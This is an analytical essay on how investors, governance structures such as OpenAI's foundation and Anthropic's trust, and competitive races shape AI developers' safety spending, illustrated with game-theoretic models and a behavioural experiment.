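The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides whether to do more safety training with its own data, and the agencies then compete for customers. An agency's cost for each sale is a + b ÷ S^β, where S is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot. The term a covers costs that more data cannot reduce, b is the accident cost that data can reduce, and β sets how quickly that accident cost falls as S grows. If β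 is 1, doubling the data halves it.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's equations, a cut in one agency's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ) times as much to that agency as to the industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0 to 1 as their services become more alike.

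With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each agency then wants about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, but about 3% less than would maximise profits and consumers' benefits together. The 3% figure leaves out any direct harm to consumers from accidents.

The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every agency but the fees return only part of the benefit. If the provider charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency, it recovers half. Suppose also that its general-purpose data is less relevant to the agencies' work, so it needs four times as much data to be twice as useful to them. Then, while the agencies also do their own safety training, the provider buys only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it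 to do more, but each negotiates alone. They make up the shortfall themselves, so the chatbots are just as safe but at a higher cost. If the agencies do no training, a shortfall at the provider makes the chatbots less safe.

In Tsoy's model, moving some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability increases spending on safety if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it can reduce that spending by lowering profits.

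Rivalry therefore encourages safety in Tsoy's model but speed in the investor's example. This is because the agencies in the model bear the losses from accidents soon after they happen, and they lose nothing by taking time over training, since the model has no release dates. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that more data reliably reduces. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic corresponds to the provider, the party more likely to underinvest.

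Trout makes the same distinction between everyday accidents and catastrophes. Developers work hard to stop models from inventing facts, because a company that solved the problem would win customers. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward, partly because customers cannot tell who is doing it well. A developer with a 4% risk of catastrophe per release would still have a 66% chance of getting through ten releases without one. A developer with a 2% risk would have an 82% chance, so both would probably have clean records.

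## How investors press a developer, and what holds them off

Outside shareholders elect few or no directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors have influenced these companies less through votes than through money, computing power and private argument. In the documented cases, investors pressed companies over how they were organised, who ran them and what they said in public.

### Money with conditions

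When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a nonprofit controlled the company, which capped what investors could earn. Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the new investors could take their money back, or renegotiate the price, if OpenAI did not remove the cap and become a more conventional company within two years.

SoftBank set a shorter deadline. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and it announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $20 billion it stood to lose. It completed the restructuring on October 28, two months early.

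Despite the deadline, investors did not dictate the result. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed taking control away from the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop this. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and SoftBank still paid in full.

Neither condition is known to have required OpenAI to release a model sooner. Amazon's terms come closer, because $35 billion of its investment depends on a listing or a technological milestone. If OpenAI had to borrow that sum at an illustrative rate of 10% a year, each month of delay would cost about $290 million, which executives can calculate without Amazon raising it.

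Anthropic's suppliers made similar promises. The chip designer AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips, and Google had offered another $20 billion subject to conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the two companies bought $12.5 billion of shares outright in November 2026, which counted towards their earlier promises. That part of the money no longer depends on Anthropic meeting any conditions.

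Suppliers still have rights under their contracts. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such rights to press the company. Anthropic could probably resist such pressure with its present cash. It had $131 billion on hand before going public and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. It has about $71 billion of commitments due in the year from September 30, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days.

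### Computing power and staff shares in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors held stakes in a subsidiary and had no vote on the matter. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. Four days later Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

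OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft, which supplied its compute. Much of Microsoft's investment consisted of cloud services it had yet to deliver, and Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. "We are below them, above them, around them," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher. Nadella offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned.

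Those employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value that spring, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some other investors looked into suing the board. The employees had other motives too. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors would not explain their decision in any detail. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

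OpenAI's independent review concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. These explanations overlap. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also said that over that weekend the directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. By his account, executives warned that OpenAI might not survive without Altman, and Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Messages disclosed in the case show that Altman and Nadella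 discussed who should sit on the new board.

Toner's reply makes sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped the work, but after Microsoft's offer it probably would not have. Much the same team could have continued the research on the same supplier's chips, at a company with no nonprofit overseeing it. The board could legally dismiss a chief executive, but it could not stop an investor from hiring the staff.

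No public evidence shows that an investor asked for less testing that weekend. The fight was over who would run the company. Still, any OpenAI director who now considers overruling Altman on safety knows that after the board fired him, he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

### Private lobbying during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's investors were divided when the company refused in early 2026 to lift its limits on military use of Claude. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six of them. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but was disappointed to see the dispute in public, and said that America's adversaries accept far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic, but Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Dario Amodei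 had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

Larger investors acted privately. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, and declined to take Anthropic's side when the matter came up. Jassy also met Amodei. The investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other shareholders to look for a solution. Their recommendations are not public.

The military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors had more reason to fear that the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which might have forced every military contractor to stop using Claude. Anthropic contested the designation, and AllMind records that in August a federal court in California ruled it unlawful retaliation.

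Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion shortly before the dispute and at $965 billion by May, so any shareholder who wanted it to give way to protect the share price had misjudged the danger. The episode also shows that some investors will support a costly principle, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the cost kept rising, because new customers arrived almost at once. In the days after the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's stores.

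### Slower growth and OpenAI's postponed listing

Investors can also press a company by becoming less eager to buy its shares. In April 2026 some of OpenAI's backers questioned its $852 billion valuation, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*. OpenAI had changed its product plans twice in six months, first in response to Google and then to Anthropic. One early backer called it "a deeply unfocused company" and asked why it was pursuing business customers and coding tools when it already had ChatGPT. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, answered that investors had wanted more shares in the last round than OpenAI had to sell.

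That backer wanted OpenAI to be more focused, which wouldn't necessarily make it less safe. OpenAI had recently dropped several projects, including the rollout of its Sora video generator and an "adult" chatbot. Such cuts can free staff and chips for a faster launch without taking any away from testing.

Other investors wanted growth. One who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic said that the price of OpenAI's latest round made sense only if the company would be worth at least $1.2 trillion when it went public, 41% more than its valuation in that round. In August OpenAI disclosed that its sales had grown 18% over the quarter while its losses deepened, which unnerved investors, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). At that rate, sales would almost double in a year, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had increased more than sevenfold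 since the end of 2025.

Anthropic then faced the same problem. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz reports that prediction market traders marked the company down by about 4% in response. With such high expectations, delaying a major model by a month could disappoint shareholders even at a company growing this fast.

A company keeps the money it raised from selling shares even if their price later falls. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, about 8% below the first day's close, but the company lost none of the money it had raised. Shareholders bear the loss, including staff paid partly in shares. A lower price also makes the next share sale harder. For OpenAI, raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion means giving up about 1.6% of the company rather than 1.4%. That extra dilution hardly matters, but failing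 to raise the $20 billion would be a serious problem.

OpenAI decided in September to postpone its listing. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported the decision along with appeals from Altman and Amodei for slower development. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and Altman gave safety as a reason not to go public yet. But investors had learned of the slower growth only weeks before, so it was also a poor time to sell shares. By staying private, OpenAI avoids publishing quarterly results and watching a daily share price, but it remains dependent on private investors, who have since become harder to persuade.

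A developer's promise to slow down can affect investors through its customers. A start-up that builds its product on Claude or ChatGPT has reason to want the next version on time. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had worried some of these start-ups, though the effect on the companies' planned listings was unclear.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

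OpenAI tried to reduce investor pressure by limiting investors' profits. When it created a subsidiary to raise money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

A cap like this can make risk less attractive. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and so can receive at most $1 billion. A cautious plan would make the stake worth $500 million for certain. A riskier plan has a one-in-four chance of making it worth $4 billion, and otherwise leaves nothing. Without the cap, the investor prefers the riskier plan because it is worth $1 billion on average. The cap reduces that average to $250 million, so the investor prefers the cautious plan. But the cap has no effect on risks whose payoffs would stay below it.

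OpenAI abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. A stake of that size would be worth about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, so the charity meant to restrain the company also gains a great deal when its share price rises.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions. Under California's agreement, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

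Investors have no formal part in release decisions or in overseeing them. Normally, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. The Foundation can replace the directors, and the attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation neglects its duties.

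The people who hold these powers may not want to use them. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined it in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote.

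There is no well-known case of the committee stopping a release that Altman wanted. The board's power to dismiss him failed its one real test, under the old structure, and the causes of that failure remain, because employees own shares and Microsoft and Amazon supply compute as well as capital.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more thoroughly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, could at first choose one of the company's five directors. That number was to rise over time or as the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now chooses four of the seven directors.

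Anthropic's investors used to choose one director themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter shortly before the listing, identifies her as Yasmin Razavi. Shareholders as a whole now elect directors to that seat and to those of Dario and Daniela Amodei, but the seven co-founders control the outcome through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. That percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells.

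The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's existing shareholders had to approve this arrangement. Buyers of the publicly traded shares split the remaining 49.9% of the vote with other holders of the same class. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google holds 13.4%, both in shares with almost no voting rights.

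Outside shareholders would regain some influence if most of the founders could not agree, because the founders' share would then vote in the same proportions as the public's shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. An impatient investor would then need more than one election to replace most of the board, and would still have no say over the trust's seats.

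The trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three and dismiss Amodei, but only if the trust fills all its seats. One was vacant in October 2026, which left three directors on each side. Amodei would then have had the deciding vote on most matters because, as loops points out, the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under Anthropic's safety framework, Amodei and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' AI already poses, according to Sharma (2026),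 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because a company in a race will be tempted to use that argument often.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. The trustees choose their own successors, but founders helped select the first trustees. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of this proves that the trustees would defer to management, but a trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic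 has a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

No public dispute has yet tested the trust. Anthropic has strong protection against outside shareholders but much weaker protection against its own founders. If the founders want to hurry, only the trust's directors can stop them from inside the company, and the founders may be able to overrule the trust by winning over the staff.

Founders who are protected from shareholders can also ignore those who want more caution. At Meta's annual meetings, investors raised child safety for years, and the company, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety concerns, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Anthropic's founders could reject a shareholder's proposal for longer testing as easily as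 a proposal to test less.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the public interest, but Delaware law gives them wide discretion. An informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest satisfies the law as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which many funds and some wealthy individuals could afford. Someone harmed by Claude can seek damages under ordinary law but cannot sue the directors under this rule for giving the public too little weight. Courts have decided very few such cases, so nobody knows how much imbalance they would tolerate.

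Enforcing the terms of Anthropic's trust is much harder. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep them throughout the case. Excluding the shares that Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold without ordinary votes, a tenth of the company's shares would cost around $100 billion at the offer price. In practice, enforcement is up to the trustees, the company and the founders, who have separate rights to sue.

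Public benefit status therefore rarely forces directors to put safety ahead of profit. Axios expected some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares because of that status. Strong demand when the company went public suggests that any discount was small, or that buyers did not expect it to sacrifice much profit.

### What investors add to the founders' own hurry

None of these cases includes an order to cut a particular safety test. Such an order might well stay private unless a court forced companies to hand over their messages, as happened in Musk's lawsuit. Those messages showed an investor discussing who should govern OpenAI. Funding that comes with deadlines and demands for growth probably makes executives less willing to delay a release, but this is an inference. An executive who cut a test under this pressure might never have discussed it with an investor.

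Founders also have their own reasons to move fast. Many think the most capable developer will have the most influence over how AI turns out, and that they would use that influence better than their rivals. They are also shareholders. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

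Investors' clearest effect is to let a developer operate on a larger scale. OpenAI's revenue covered only 38% of its costs in 2025. Without outside money, it would have had to spend far less on chips and research, however much Altman wanted to go faster. Investors have this effect even when they apply no pressure, and giving founders or trustees voting power does not reduce it.

Investors also make it harder to change course. A founder who becomes more worried about AI can cancel a project, but cannot easily return billions of dollars the company has already spent. In 2023 Microsoft helped restore a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. A later board might face employees and suppliers who stand to lose much more.

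Anthropic's founders cannot be outvoted by shareholders and have plenty of cash, but they still compete at the frontier. They have given up some revenue, for example by not building image and video generators, and they delayed general access to a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Not building the generators freed compute for research and safety priorities, so it did not necessarily slow the company's main models.

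## How rivalry turns a wish for speed into less safety work

Rivalry can make a developer cut its safety work even if no investor asks for speed. A company that tests carefully while a competitor rushes may lose the market and still suffer from whatever the competitor releases. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

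### A game with two companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses whether to test its model. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips testing, it finishes sooner and has an 80% chance of winning. The winner collects the prize unless its model causes a disaster, in which case nobody gets anything. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner tested its model and 20% if it didn't.

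If both companies test, each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one skips testing, it expects 0.8 × 0.80 × 100 = 64 and its rival expects 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19. If both skip, each expects 0.5 × 0.80 × 100 = 40.

| Company's expected gain | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 47.5 | 19 |
| Company skips | 64 | 40 |

Each company expects a higher payoff from skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and expect 40 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both tested. The chance of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. The payoffs already include this danger, so neither company has overlooked it. Game theorists call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*.

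If its rival tests, a company does better to test too once skipping would give it more than about a 41% risk of disaster. Between 41% and 62%, each company does best by copying the other, so both might test or both might skip, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 62%, testing is better whatever the rival does.

Axios describes the real race as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that label. In this game, the label is right only when the companies believe the danger they face is below 41%.

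### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between AI developers. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by cutting precautions when µ is small.

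A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first may not be a great advantage and because a disaster might damage the wider economy.

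In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. It values winning s × e more than letting a rival win. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster.

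In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. In the third, every team knows the capability of all the others. The leader then cuts its precautions until the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting further, which makes the leader's safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead would accept a 90% chance of disaster.

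With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the danger because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous one. For example, if µ is 1 and e is 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

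### When rivals can respond

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible when the leading AI model gets ahead of that knowledge.

Their results depend on three numbers: g, the pace of safety knowledge as a fraction of the companies' top speed; α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that start level cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Between these thresholds, both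 racing and restraint can last. The invented game has much the same three zones. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because companies have less to gain by outrunning it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing more about a rival helps. They also considered companies that can hide a new AI model until they release it. The longer the model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival responds, so in the middle zone restraint may survive only if this delay is short. The two models give different results about information partly because they concern different facts. News that a rival is close behind may frighten a leader into cutting its tests, while proof that the rival has slowed down may let the leader keep them.

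Trust between rivals also affects whether they race. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company can stop for good but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race forever, and seeing each other's decisions sooner can at first make things worse, because each waits for the other to stop first.

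The paper opens with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. His answer fits a company in the middle zone, where stopping is the best response to a rival that stops, but it also fits a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would favour a pause for everyone and then profit by breaking it. Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get.

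### More companies and more money

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

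Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. In an invented example, AGI has a 40% chance of earning its maker 100 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 20, so it would not build AGI. If a rival is already building it, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60. A firm that joins has an even chance of being the maker and expects to lose 40, assuming that its entry adds no danger.

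Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, but can make it safer in a market with few firms, because each firm can then afford more safety work alongside its research. If this is right, cutting funding to a few large developers would slow them down but might make each new model less safe.

### Less time for safety research

Rivalry can also reduce safety work even if every developer keeps spending the same share of its budget on safety. In Gan's model, three developers divide their compute among serving customers, making models more capable, and researching safety, which always gets 5%. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

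The danger each month is:

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both dangers by 64%. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn, but it keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the extra learning matters more.

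Racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would put 0.06% of their compute into that research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Safety research would remove about 79% of the final model's danger in the race and 99.7% under the rule.

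Restraint by one company achieves much less than the common rule would. If a single developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the common rule would bring.

Gan presents these figures as consequences of a scenario, not as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of competition so that they would choose to do so. If catastrophe at full speed is only 25% likely, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the race would take less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes developers choose to spend half their compute on research. Gan also leaves out developers'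 earnings from customers during the race, which could change their preferred speed.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to make sure those controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no penalties. Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead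 of regulating them at the signing.

Officials have since met the six signatories to set deadlines, The Jerusalem Post reports (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). According to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

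The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. It could still make the race safer if audits led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Developers cancel some of the benefit by racing harder, and they put all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

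Audits might also help in a way that Gan does not model. If they showed each company that its rivals were not secretly pulling ahead, they could support the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

### An experiment with paired players

Real people may not respond to a race as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

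Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players with a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those with 60%, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not play Unsafe more often. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

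The rules may partly explain why the higher risk did not deter people. A single Unsafe move is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% risk even in the harshest group and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. This makes a small cut in safety very tempting, but a rival can make the same calculation.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 choices by 338 people. If an opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the player's own last move and position in the race. This does not prove that one move caused the next, since both players were also reacting to what had happened earlier.

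The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest analyses, after both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 26%, a result that barely reached statistical significance. The other analysis found a smaller effect that could be due to chance. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead tended to raise their odds of choosing it again.

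Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setback threatened only the winner's own earnings, whereas a developer's executives would also be deciding about risks to other people, which might make them more careful or less.

### Shared markets and safer products

The invented game gives the loser nothing, but OpenAI and Anthropic both have large sales, and their customers can switch. Suppose instead that the winner gets 60 and the runner-up 40, unless a disaster wipes out both. If the other company tests, skipping now brings 46, slightly less than the 47.5 from testing. If the other company skips, testing brings 37 and skipping brings 40. Both companies can now settle on testing if each expects the other to test. The original dilemma returns if the winner takes more than about 63% of the market. If the winner takes less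 than about 53%, testing is better whatever the other company does.

Gan's model gives a similar result. If arriving early matters half as much to winning the prize, racing developers put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. Anthropic grew rapidly in 2026 while OpenAI's growth slowed, which suggests that an early lead in AI does not decide who wins the market, but also gives whoever is ahead little reason to slow down.

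Testing can also help a company win customers. In the invented game, a company that skips testing while its rival tests wins 80% of the time. If that fell below about 58%, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Customers who value reliability could lower the figure that far by waiting for the tested model, though this would protect tests for everyday faults more than tests for rare disasters.

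### Whether a leader can raise standards for everyone

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions because customers, staff and governments come to expect them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year, although governments were asking for such policies at the time.

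In the original game, a company that promises to test can't persuade its rival to do the same. The rival still does better by skipping the tests, and the promise reduces the first company's expected gain from 40 to 19. In the version where the runner-up gets 40, a believable promise is enough to persuade the rival, which now does better by testing if the first company tests.

The published models differ in much the same way. UChicago News reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals respond to one firm's credible commitment by slowing down, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond depends on how much each developer would keep without winning. If the prize is more than three times that amount, a little restraint by one of three developers makes the others slow down. If the prize is less than that, they speed up.

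A leader may do more good by reducing the time that caution takes. If it publishes a quicker way to test, rivals lose less time by testing too. Gan found that sharing capability research would help even more. If every developer published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released.

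A company can lead by example only while others see it as a serious competitor. In the original game, a company that is the only one to test wins one time in five. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep up with less careful rivals, even if that means cutting some of the precautions it hoped they would copy.

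## What follows when a researcher refuses and can be replaced

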